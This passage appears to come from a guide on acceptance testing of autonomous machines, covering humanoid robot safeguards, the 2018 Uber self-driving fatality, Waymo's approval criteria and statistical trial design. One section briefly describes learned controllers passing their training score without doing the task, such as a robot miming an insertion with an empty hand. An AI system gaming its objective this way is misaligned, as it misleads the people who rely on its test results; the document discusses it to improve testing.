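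In 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the US robot maker Agility Robotics, told an industry conference that no humanoid could yet safely share a space with people and that the industry lacked even a basic emergency stop button (Tech Briefs, 2025). A 2026 article in Mint describes several interim measures. Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Dexmate puts its robots on wheeled bases that hold the heavy batteries, and one of its founders says the robots will not fall. The German company Neura says its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself.

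The wheeled base is the strongest of these measures where the work doesn't require legs, because it removes most of the falling hazard. The cage leaves the hazard in place but protects people even if the robot's software fails. Neura's collapse relies on a robot that has already partly failed, so a test should disable different joints in turn and check where the robot lands.

Makers told Mint that they knew of no serious injury or death caused by a humanoid. This is limited reassurance because few of the robots work close to people.

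Nvidia has announced a safety system that reads sensor data and stops a humanoid robot when conditions are unsafe. Nvidia's robotics director, Amit Goel, said that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" have to communicate often. This communication could help the safety system choose between standing still and crouching, but it also makes the system less independent of the AI it supervises. Before relying on the system beside people, testers should therefore hang the robot from a hoist and test it both with the connection cut and with false data sent through the connection.

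## The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 road test

Testers can use a fence or distance to keep people away from a robot on a hoist, but not from a car on a public road. Developers of self-driving cars have therefore relied on a safety driver, who sits at the wheel while the computer drives and takes over if it makes a mistake. This safeguard failed on the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car.

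The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's data, cabin video and the driver's phone records. Uber supplied much of this data, but investigators checked the car's movements against Volvo's recorders.

### The last six seconds

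The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar, computers and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile (18 km) test route, and the computer had been driving for 19 minutes. The dry road had street lighting and a speed limit of 45 miles per hour (72 km/h).

| Time before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
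|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | A vehicle outside the car's path | The radar detected her. The driver had just looked down. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle, either stationary or moving along the next lane | The car continued at almost 45 mph. |
| 2.6 to 2.5 s | A bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane | The car continued at the same speed. |
| 1.5 s | An unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her. |
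| 1.2 s | A bicycle in the car's path | It was too late to steer around her. The software began a one-second delay before braking. |
| About 1 s | The same | The driver looked up. |
| 0.2 s | The same | The delay ended, an alert sounded, and the software began a plan to slow down gently. |
| 0.02 s | The same | The driver turned the steering wheel. |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

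The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. Whenever it changed Herzberg's type, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, though a few successive ones would have shown her walking steadily across the road. It might have predicted a crossing from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her that way.

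Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked. Its drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that moved into the road. The company had prepared its drivers for a hazard that its software design did not account for. A hazard analysis covering both the car and the driver during tests could have exposed this mismatch.

Uber added the delay before braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software held back the brakes for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave the driver no audible warning when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software braked hard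 only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

The driver got a warning 0.2 seconds before impact. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. That alert may have been less urgent, but nobody could have avoided the collision in 0.2 seconds.

The delay and the limit on how fast braking could increase both mattered. Based on the speeds in NTSB's timeline, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. Under the rate limit, however, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level, and the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision,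 and raised the rate limit to 20 metres per second cubed.

### How one person became the main safeguard

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried a driver and an event tagger, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for the driver to do, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people.

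Recording events took the tagger's attention away from the road, so the tagger was not strictly a safety observer. But a second person could still notice a hazard, and would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television. If two people each look away a third of the time, independently, both are looking away a ninth of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because colleagues talk and each may rely on the other to watch.

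Uber's modifications also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system was also rated for pedestrians only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. A British organisation, Thatcham Research, provided better evidence by repeating the crash on a closed course with a dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before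 hitting it.

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, about nine months after the crash, it had removed both obstacles by moving its own radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking command took priority. Volvo's braking system was the closest thing the car had to runtime assurance. Without it, Uber's driver had no independent backup, whereas the X-62A's safety pilots had automatic safety trips.

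Each car had a camera facing the driver, so Uber could have checked whether its drivers were paying attention. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate how common phone use was. Finding 18 cases with so few checks should have prompted a systematic review. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe driver's video before the crash.

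### Why people stop watching

The cabin video shows that the driver was looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

The NTSB links this behaviour to automation complacency, a decline in how well people monitor an automated system. It cites, among other evidence, a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people supervised simulated industrial systems, and a 2001 study of air traffic controllers by Metzger and Parasuraman. Investigators have also seen the effect in aircraft accidents and in the grounding of a passenger ship. Across this research, people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails.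 The effect is weaker when the task is simple.

One likely reason is that monitoring gives the driver little feedback. Suppose a car needs the driver to intervene once every 500 laps on average. A driver who completes 73 laps, as this driver had on the Tempe route, has about an 86% chance of never having to intervene. An inattentive driver would then have the same experience as an attentive one, and would learn that looking away does no harm.

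Even a monitor who is looking at the road may respond late. Someone who is steering already knows the car's speed and position and has a foot near the brake, while a monitor first has to recognise the hazard and then decide whether the computer will deal with it. If the computer nearly always brakes in time, the monitor gets into the habit of waiting a moment longer. Uber added to this problem by instructing drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent.

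Complacency does not fully explain the driver's conduct, because she deliberately broke a rule she had been taught when she streamed a show. The experiments mainly concern people whose attention drifts from a task they are trying to do. Both rule-breaking and drifting attention can get worse as the software improves. A test plan should therefore keep or strengthen its checks on the driver after a long run without faults, even though a team will be most tempted to relax them then. Uber removed the second person when its software was improving.

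### Designing the safety observer's job

A test plan can work out how quickly the safety driver must respond from how long a hazard will be visible and how long the machine needs to stop. In Tempe, the car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg about 74 metres ahead. Braking tests showed that it could stop in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve.

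This estimate is cautious because it appears to subtract the whole stopping time. The braking distance was about 21 metres, which the car would cover in 1.1 seconds at full speed, so the driver could have started braking as late as about 2.8 seconds after the curve. Either figure gives a usable limit. Before road tests begin, the team can measure each driver's response to unexpected faults on a closed course, then set the test speed so that the slowest acceptable response still leaves room to stop. When Uber resumed testing, it drove at no more than 25 mph, which shortens the braking distance to about 7 metres.

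A team should check visibility with human eyes from the driver's seat, in the darkest conditions it plans to test in, because a camera may not show everything a driver can see. When police repeated the approach at night, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague in dark clothing from 194 metres. In the dashboard video, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. The police figure is somewhat generous, because the officer was driving slowly and knew where to look. The team should also check visibility on curves, where drivers tend to look along their own lane and may miss someone at the side.

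The person monitoring a test should have no other task. Recording an event on Uber's tablet took only one or two touches, but the driver had to look away from the road to make them. A second person can record events instead, or the driver can record them by voice after the car has stopped.

Uber's drivers could take control at any time by steering, braking or pressing a button. A test plan should tell drivers to do so as soon as they are in doubt. Like the operators at Yokkaichi, they may hesitate if an unnecessary intervention counts against the test. The way a team reports its results can add to this pressure. California requires developers to report how often their systems disengage, and critics cited by the NTSB warn that this can encourage companies to let a system keep driving closer to its safety limits.

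A shorter shift would not have prevented this crash, though shift length should still be limited. The driver had been on driving duty for about 45 minutes, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Uber had allowed up to 10 hours of driving, but later limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2.

Attention checks would have addressed the actual failure. Uber's new cameras sound a chime when the driver has looked away for several seconds, and send a report to a supervisor. This is a major improvement, but several seconds may be too long when the driver has only 2 or 3 seconds to react. The plan should set the alarm to sound well before that, and have the car slow down if the driver doesn't look up. Supervisors should also test drivers with occasional simulated faults on a closed course, because cameras can miss a driver who is looking at the road but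 thinking about something else.

Better training alone would probably not have prevented the crash. The driver had completed a three-week course with practice on a closed track, and investigators ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge as a factor. Training is still necessary because drivers need to know the software's weaknesses, such as its trouble with jaywalkers, and to practise sudden takeovers. Uber's later programme requires at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, and teaches the two crew members how to communicate.

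### Responsibility for the crash

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The agency makes findings about safety and does not assign blame or legal liability. The driver told investigators that she was attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradict this. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

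Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but investigators found serious faults in how the company managed its tests. The Advanced Technologies Group had over 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in that work. The investigators listed poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and the lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

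The driver was responsible for watching the road, and she chose not to. But a company that relies on one person's attention has to plan for lapses, and only Uber could have kept a second person in the car, left the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on or reviewed the cabin video. It also had evidence that drivers were using their phones.

Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and tests showed a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. The NTSB lists her crossing as a contributing factor. Signs prohibited crossing there, but a brick path on the central strip looked like a walkway, and the city later replaced it with rocks. For a test planner, her behaviour does little to excuse the failure, because people who are distracted, drunk or impaired by drugs are a normal part of traffic, and an operating envelope for public roads has to include them.

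Insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department also contributed to the crash. The state didn't require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan if a person was in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked only for voluntary safety reports and did not evaluate them. By late 2019, it had received 16, while 62 developers held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the reports mandatory and assess them, including how companies monitor their drivers. Pennsylvania had already issued guidance in July 2018 that calls for either a second person in the car or enhanced driver training at speeds above 25 mph. Officials there said the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance.

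### How Waymo approves cars with no safety driver

Some companies have since moved the human monitor out of the driver's seat or removed the role. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it at first put an employee in the front passenger seat. The employee could watch the road but had no steering wheel or brake pedal, and so had fewer ways to prevent a collision than the driver in Tempe.

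Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve acceptance criteria Waymo uses to approve driverless service. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company applies them before major changes, including safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle types.

One of Waymo's criteria applies almost directly to the Tempe crash. Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and compares its software with a reference driver. One reference driver is a model of someone who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. Waymo scores the software on whether it avoids more collisions than this driver and whether the injuries are less severe, and sets a minimum passing score for each group of scenarios. Uber's 2018 software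 would have done badly on a simulation of the Tempe crash, because an attentive driver could have stopped.

Another criterion compares the cars' predicted number of collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with that of human drivers. The prediction combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of how events could have turned out. When a safety driver takes over during a test, a simulation can continue the event as if the driver had not, to show whether the software alone would have caused a collision.

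Waymo also has to consider problems a driver would normally solve. A car that stops in a bad place may block traffic or need someone to collect it, so the company sets target rates for improper stops and strandings. It also checks how well its tests cover the most dangerous situations it can foresee, and tracks how often it discovers new ones. If engineers are still finding new types of severe conflict every week, they have good reason to doubt that their list of dangerous situations is complete. Other criteria cover traffic rules, cybersecurity, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists.

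Waymo considers the twelve results together instead of combining them into a single score because, Favarò and colleagues argue, nobody can yet add up such different risks into one reliable number. A steering committee and a Safety Board have assigned roles in the decision. After release, Waymo compares its predictions with what happens on the road. The supporting evidence goes into a safety case, which *Building a credible case for safety* describes as a formal explanation of why a company considers its vehicle safe enough to operate without a human driver.

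Outsiders can use this structure but cannot check how strictly Waymo applies it. The 2025 paper gives no numerical targets, and its authors all worked for the company. They write that industry and regulators must agree on which measures to use before setting minimum benchmarks. Without targets, readers can't tell what result would lead Waymo to reject a release. The steering committee and the Safety Board are also internal, so the company approves its own releases.

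Waymo's approach is still much more demanding than Uber's was when it removed its second crew member. Each approval covers a specific combination of hardware, software, vehicle, area and fleet size, so a good record in one city does not by itself justify driverless operation in another. A test plan can apply the same principle to any safety observer. Before removing one, the team should list the hazards the observer was there to catch and show, with separate evidence, that the remaining safeguards catch them.

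## A learned driving manoeuvre retested against independent criteria

Waymo has published its acceptance criteria but not the limits it applies. A much smaller study of G-Maneuver, a learned controller for the J-turn, reports the limits it used, its trial counts and its failures. In a J-turn, a car reversing at speed spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. Engineers study the manoeuvre as a last resort for when braking alone can't prevent a collision.

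The controller's original developers reported a success rate of 90.11%. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, retested it in 1,152 simulated trials. It completed the reversal in 215 trials (18.7%) and met all the acceptance criteria in 195 (16.9%).

The retest was independent of the controller's training but not of its developers, since Arab also co-wrote the original paper. This makes the low figure somewhat more credible, because developers seldom gain from making their own controller look bad. But the team was also presenting a new test method, and a large drop makes that method look more useful.

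### How the controller reached 90.11%

In *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers*, Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025) developed the controller in CARLA, a driving simulator. One language model adds detail to the request for a J-turn, a second proposes throttle, steering and brake settings, and a third checks those settings against limits. After each simulated turn, the models receive feedback in words, such as advice to steer more gently because the car turned 12 degrees too far, without any change to their weights.

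The output is a schedule of fixed commands for five phases, from reversing to the final braking, with a rule for when to start each phase. The two most important rules set the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and how far it turns before it steers the opposite way. Timing is critical because the car cannot undo a late switch once it is spinning.

The developers tuned the schedule to minimise a cost:

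cost = *a* × heading error + *b* × collision + *c* × jerk

The heading error is the difference between the final turn and 180 degrees, the collision term is 1 or 0, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A trial counted as a success if the heading error was below 10 degrees.

The 90.11% success rate applies to a simulated sedan on a dry road, always starting from the same condition. A sports coupé succeeded in 70.57% of trials. The sedan's figure also appears to include the trials the team used for tuning. Azdam and colleagues describe 100 runs, but 100 runs can't produce a rate of 90.11%, so the number of trials is unclear. The results also depend heavily on the tolerance. In a separate comparison with the sedan, 76% of turns came within 7 degrees of the target and only 31% within 3 degrees.

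### What the retest varied

Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran one trial for every combination of six settings in CARLA, with no other vehicles or obstacles. They chose the settings by asking how the manoeuvre could go wrong: the car could turn too little or too far, exceed the grip of its tyres, spin out of control or roll too much.

| What varied | Settings | Share of trials accepted |
|---|---|---|
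| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain | 20.1%, 20.1%, 4.9%, 22.6% |
| Wait between placing the car in the scene and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 seconds | 0% at 0.5 seconds, otherwise 17.0% to 27.1% |
| Reverse speed at which steering starts, and turn at which counter-steering starts | 6, 10, 14 or 18 m/s, combined with 75, 90 or 105 degrees | 0% to 56.2%, depending on the combination |
| Time of day | Day, night | 16.8%, 17.0% |
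| Recording time after the manoeuvre | 0, 5, 10 seconds | 16.7% to 17.2% |

The car turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees, and too far in 271. The effect of the turn settings depended on the speed. Delaying the counter-steer helped at 10 metres per second but prevented the car from completing the turn at 6. A team that varied one setting at a time could have missed this.

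### Criteria the controller was not trained to meet

The retest has two acceptance criteria. The first, completion, requires the car to turn between 170 and 190 degrees while the controller is active. The second, recoverability, requires the car to be settled when control is handed back. Throughout the last half second before then, the car may rotate at no more than 20 degrees per second, and its sideslip (the angle between the direction it points and the direction it travels) may not exceed 15 degrees.

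| Quantity | Training cost | Simulator test software's built-in score | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Final error from 180 degrees | Within 25 degrees over the whole run | Within 10 degrees while the controller is active |
| Rotation at hand-back | Not included | Not included | At most 20 degrees per second |
| Sideslip at hand-back | Not included | Not included | At most 15 degrees |
| Collision | Adds to the cost | Fails the trial | Not included |
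| Jerk | Adds to the cost | Not included | Not included |

Unlike the training cost, the recoverability criterion distinguishes a car that has settled at 180 degrees from one that is still sliding as it gets there. However, it removed only 20 of the 215 completed turns.

The choice of criteria had a larger effect on which settings looked best. The best combination under the built-in score was 18 metres per second with counter-steering at 105 degrees, which succeeded in 54.2% of trials. In the retest, none of the 96 trials with that combination completed the turn under control. The car typically turned 158 degrees under control, then drifted the rest of the way after the controller finished. A team that relied on the built-in score would have taken this combination, which used the fastest speed setting, to the test track.

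The built-in score also counted 115 trials as failures although they met the retest's criteria. In 73 of these, the only reason was a collision signal that the simulator produced while resetting the scene.

Acceptance criteria should therefore include quantities that the training objective leaves out. A controller can score well in training without doing its task, as with a badly weighted reward for the distillation column, and an acceptance test that uses the same score will miss the same failures. For example, *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, describes a robot that let a bottle slip and then made the insertion movement with an empty hand. That trial could have passed a criterion based only on the hand's path.

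Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 methods of scoring robot behaviour. They explain that a scoring method can agree with people on ordinary trials but fail on the unusual ones that training steers a robot towards. They propose scoring each trial both with the method used in training and with several methods the robot has never been trained on, then reporting how many trials pass only the training method. This check is sensible, but most measurements of this failure come from language models, and researchers have hardly studied it in robots.

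Some acceptance criteria will inevitably overlap with the training objective. The purpose of a J-turn is to turn the car around, so heading belongs in both. The additional criteria should come from the hazard analysis and from what the car must do after the turn, which is drive normally.

### Whether the two rates are comparable

Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute most of the drop, from 90.11% to 16.9%, to conditions that stayed fixed during training. Their explanation is only partly convincing, because the two rates measure different things.

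The main problem is that the retest changed the controller as well as its surroundings. The developers tuned the controller's schedule, including the speed and turn at which it switches phases, so most of the 12 combinations in the retest must differ from the tuned controller. Neither paper gives the tuned values. Testing other values shows how sensitive the manoeuvre is to timing, but not how often the tuned controller would fail in rain.

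Two of the conditions are also questionable. No trial with a 0.5-second wait succeeded, probably because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension after the software placed it in the scene, and a real car does not start that way. In the fog trials, the car was already rolling at 0.49 metres per second at the start, so the effect of fog cannot be separated from that of the car's initial motion.

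These choices account for much of the gap. At the 10 m/s setting, 139 of 288 trials met the criteria. Without the fog trials and the shortest wait, at least 125 of 162 did, or 77%. This figure is too favourable because it uses the best speed, chosen after the results were known. But it shows that the 16.9% figure depends heavily on which settings the team put in the grid. Averaging over a grid also gives every combination equal weight, regardless of how often a car would meet it on the road.

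The retest gives much better evidence about where the controller fails than about how often it fails. The controller never succeeded in six of the 12 combinations, and the original tests could not have revealed this because they used a single starting condition.

### Two turns with a real car

The physical evidence consists of two J-turns made in an open parking lot by a Mini Cooper with motors on its steering, brake and throttle. Chandra Shekar and colleagues don't say whether G-Maneuver set the commands. They chose a low reverse speed of about 6 metres per second because the simulation predicted that the car could complete the turn at that speed without nearing its limits.

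| Measurement | First physical turn | Second physical turn | Mean of accepted simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rotation rate | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.246° |

Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that the indicators of movement (heading change, sideslip, and speed-adjusted rotation rate) transferred from simulation to the real car. Heading change has the best support because both turns were within 10 degrees of the target, although the second came within 0.7 degrees of failing.

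The evidence for sideslip is weaker. Its peak was 87.6 degrees on the real car and about 85 in the simulation, but the car had no sideslip sensor, so the team calculated the angle from the heading by assuming that the car kept travelling in nearly the same direction. Under that assumption, any car that turns through 180 degrees must pass through a sideslip of about 90 degrees, so the close match was almost guaranteed.

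The match in rotation rate is also uncertain. The real car reached 5.6 metres per second. The simulated runs under the original conditions reached 12.8 metres per second, with rotation peaking at 208 degrees per second. Dividing peak rotation by peak speed gives about 7 and 23 degrees per metre for the two real turns and 16 for the simulation. This check is rough because the two peaks may not have occurred at the same moment, but it doesn't show a close match.

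Force and roll clearly did not transfer from the simulation to the real car. The simulated car had several times the sideways acceleration of the real one but only about a tenth of its roll. A real car rolls more when it corners harder, so the two simulated values can't both be right. The simulated sideways acceleration peaked at an average of 17 metres per second squared, about twice what tyres can produce on dry asphalt. The team suspects the simulated suspension is too stiff.

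The simulation can therefore suggest where the car will complete the turn, but not how close it will come to rolling over. The team had chosen its test speed partly because the simulation showed a safe margin from limits such as rollover. A cautious plan would treat roll as unknown, start at an even lower speed, and measure roll on the real car before each increase in speed.

### How many trials a claim needs

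Two successful turns say very little about how often the real car would fail. Suppose each trial fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large

At any higher failure rate, a run without failures would be even less likely. For two trials, the bound is 78%, so even a controller that usually fails could have completed both parking lot trials without a failure.

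| Trials | Failures allowed | Failure rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Below 26% |
| 59 | 0 | Below 5% |
| 93 | 1 | Below 5% |
| 299 | 0 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | 0 | Below 0.1% |

Robotics teams often run far too few trials to support strong claims. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 10 to 60 physical trials for robots that handle objects.

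Allowing one failure requires 34 more trials but makes the test less likely to reject a good controller. A controller that fails 1% of the time has a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, and a 76% chance of completing 93 with at most one. Wagner argued in *Implications of robot motion planning on testing and validation* (2017) that when a system's behaviour involves chance, engineers should expect it to fail some tests and should check whether the failure rate is as low as the safety argument assumes.

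The team has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it plans 59 trials but extends the test to 93 whenever it sees one failure, a controller with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

For a machine that runs continuously, the bound is about three failures divided by the running time. Yokogawa's 35 days without a manual takeover therefore support a rate below one takeover every 12 days, assuming takeovers occur independently and at a constant rate.

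### When trials are not independent

*Physical AI* explains that a machine changes over a series of trials as gripper pads wear down, camera mounts shift and motors heat up. It may then perform worse, or occasionally better, than it did in the early trials. Changes in the surroundings can have the same effect. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) reports that after a laboratory was reorganised, a robot failed all eight trials from starting positions used in an earlier evaluation.

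*AutoEval* (2025) describes robot arms that gave similar results two months apart, so drift isn't inevitable. The arms' controllers limited force, and the motors rested for 20 minutes every six hours.

A team comparing several controllers can spread any drift evenly among them. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), researchers ran every controller from one starting position in random order before moving to the next position, and the operator didn't know which controller was running. A team running an acceptance test on a single controller could repeat a simple reference task at intervals. If the results change, the machine has probably changed too.

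Repeated conditions make a test look larger than it is. In the J-turn grid, time of day and recording time had almost no effect, so the 1,152 trials cover only 192 different driving conditions, each repeated six times with nearly the same result. Likewise, 59 successes from one starting position support a claim about that position, but not about the whole operating envelope.

Trials can also affect each other. If a robot leaves a part in the wrong place, its next job may fail as well. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a benchmark for industrial robots, recommends counting whole runs or accounting for the links between jobs. If testers count whole runs, 60 jobs in six runs without a failure show only that fewer than 39% of runs would contain a failure.

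The trial count restarts each time a team retunes the controller, and repeated attempts can produce a pass by chance. A controller that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a 59-trial test. If a team tests 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and record them all, including failures.

Keeping the acceptance conditions from the developers also helps. *CLIFT*'s researchers reused the same starting layouts in every cycle of training and testing, which makes the versions easier to compare, but developers can gradually tune a controller to those layouts. *Physical AI* recommends separating development trials from acceptance trials. It also advises running new physical trials after a change, covering the conditions that caused failures, tasks that worked before and a representative range of others.

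Stopping as soon as the results look good is a further source of error, but some tests allow for it. Snyder and colleagues compare two controllers by keeping a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they update it:

new score = old score × [1 + *k* × (new controller's result − old controller's result)]

The results range from 0 to 1, and the method sets *k*, also between 0 and 1, using only earlier trials. If *k* stays at 0.5, each pair in which only the new controller succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row raise it above 20. If the new controller is no better, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks. The team can therefore stop when the score reaches 20 and conclude that the new controller is better.

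This method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size. Partial credit helped, because a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both score zero on a pass-or-fail test. But the method only compares controllers, so a team could use it to choose one that is still too unreliable to enter service.

### Adding simulated trials to a few physical ones

A team can save physical trials by using simulation to search for failures. Chandra Shekar and colleagues tested an adaptive method that starts with the extreme settings and then follows the boundary between success and failure. When they replayed it on their existing results, it found 181 of the 195 accepted trials using 631 trials instead of 1,152. It missed two small regions where the controller occasionally succeeded. The method is useful for choosing where to test, but its trials are not a random sample, so a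 team can't use them in the failure-rate formula. The acceptance rate among them was 29%, compared with 17% for the whole grid.

In statistical model checking, software instead draws starting conditions and disturbances at random from a defined range and looks for a violation. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) sought 99% confidence that a controller would fail in at most 1% of cases. By the zero-failure formula, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, this requires 459 trials without a failure. If a controller failed, they added the failed case to its training, changed the controller and restarted verification from zero.

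They applied the method to a cart that balances a pole and to a small four-rotor drone. The final controllers passed in simulation and also worked on the real machines, including when a large fan was blowing at them. Four types of controller trained by more common methods failed in 2.6% to 54% of simulated cases.

The statistical guarantee covers only the cases that the simulator can generate. Drone controllers from an early stage of training had also passed verification, over a smaller range of conditions, but could not complete a course in a second, more detailed simulator. The course may have taken the drone outside the verified range, or the first simulator may have been too inaccurate. Thousands more trials in the first simulator would not have fixed either problem.

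Physical trials can correct some of this error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each physical trial with a simulated trial of the same situation:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (physical − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose a controller succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 60 pairs of simulated and physical trials, it succeeds in 75% of the simulated trials and 65% of the physical ones. Subtracting this 10-percentage-point gap from 80% gives an estimated real success rate of 70%. The method also gives a confidence interval, and how narrow it can be depends on how consistently the simulated and physical results agree.

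Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one controller, the correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of the physical trials. For a second, with a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. When they tested the second controller from a different set of starting positions, the correlation was close to zero and the method saved no trials. A team should therefore measure the correlation in a small set of paired simulated and physical trials before running a large simulation.

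These savings are modest, and they apply to estimates of average performance. A rare failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce probably won't appear in 60 physical trials either, so the method can't replace the zero-failure test of a safety limit.

Matching pairs are not always available. For example, a team may have physical results only for an earlier version of its controller. For such cases, *X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network to predict physical results from the available data. This could make old test records useful, but teams need to be careful with small samples, because Badithela and colleagues found that an earlier method from the same statistical family could produce confidence intervals that missed the true value more often than they should.

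Large simulations also need automatic scoring, which introduces errors. Wan and colleagues cite a scoring model whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between generated video and real recordings of the same tasks. If a scorer misses half of all failures, 59 trials without a recorded failure only support a failure rate below 10%, rather than below 5%. People should therefore check a random sample of the trials the software passed, as well as those it failed.

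The J-turn study does not yet have the data for such a correction. Its two physical turns were much slower than the simulated runs under the original conditions, and two pairs of physical and simulated turns would be too few to measure a correlation. The team would first need to simulate the Mini at the speeds it reached in the physical turns, correct the suspension model, and then add physical turns at randomly chosen settings within a range that the car's roll measurements show to be safe.

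## What laws, standards and official guidance require before service

The researchers who retested the J-turn controller could choose their own acceptance criteria because they weren't selling the car or putting it into service. A company that sells a machine or puts it into service has to comply with the law where the machine will run. Of the four documents covered here, only the EU's Machinery Regulation is law.

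| Document | Status in October 2026 | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding law that applies from 20 January 2027 | Manufacturers, importers, distributors, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary, unless a contract or national law requires it | Robot makers (part 1) and integrators (part 2) |
| US defence guidebook | Advice | Mainly government teams that test military autonomous systems |
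| Joint guidance on AI in industrial plant | Advice | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |

### The EU Machinery Regulation

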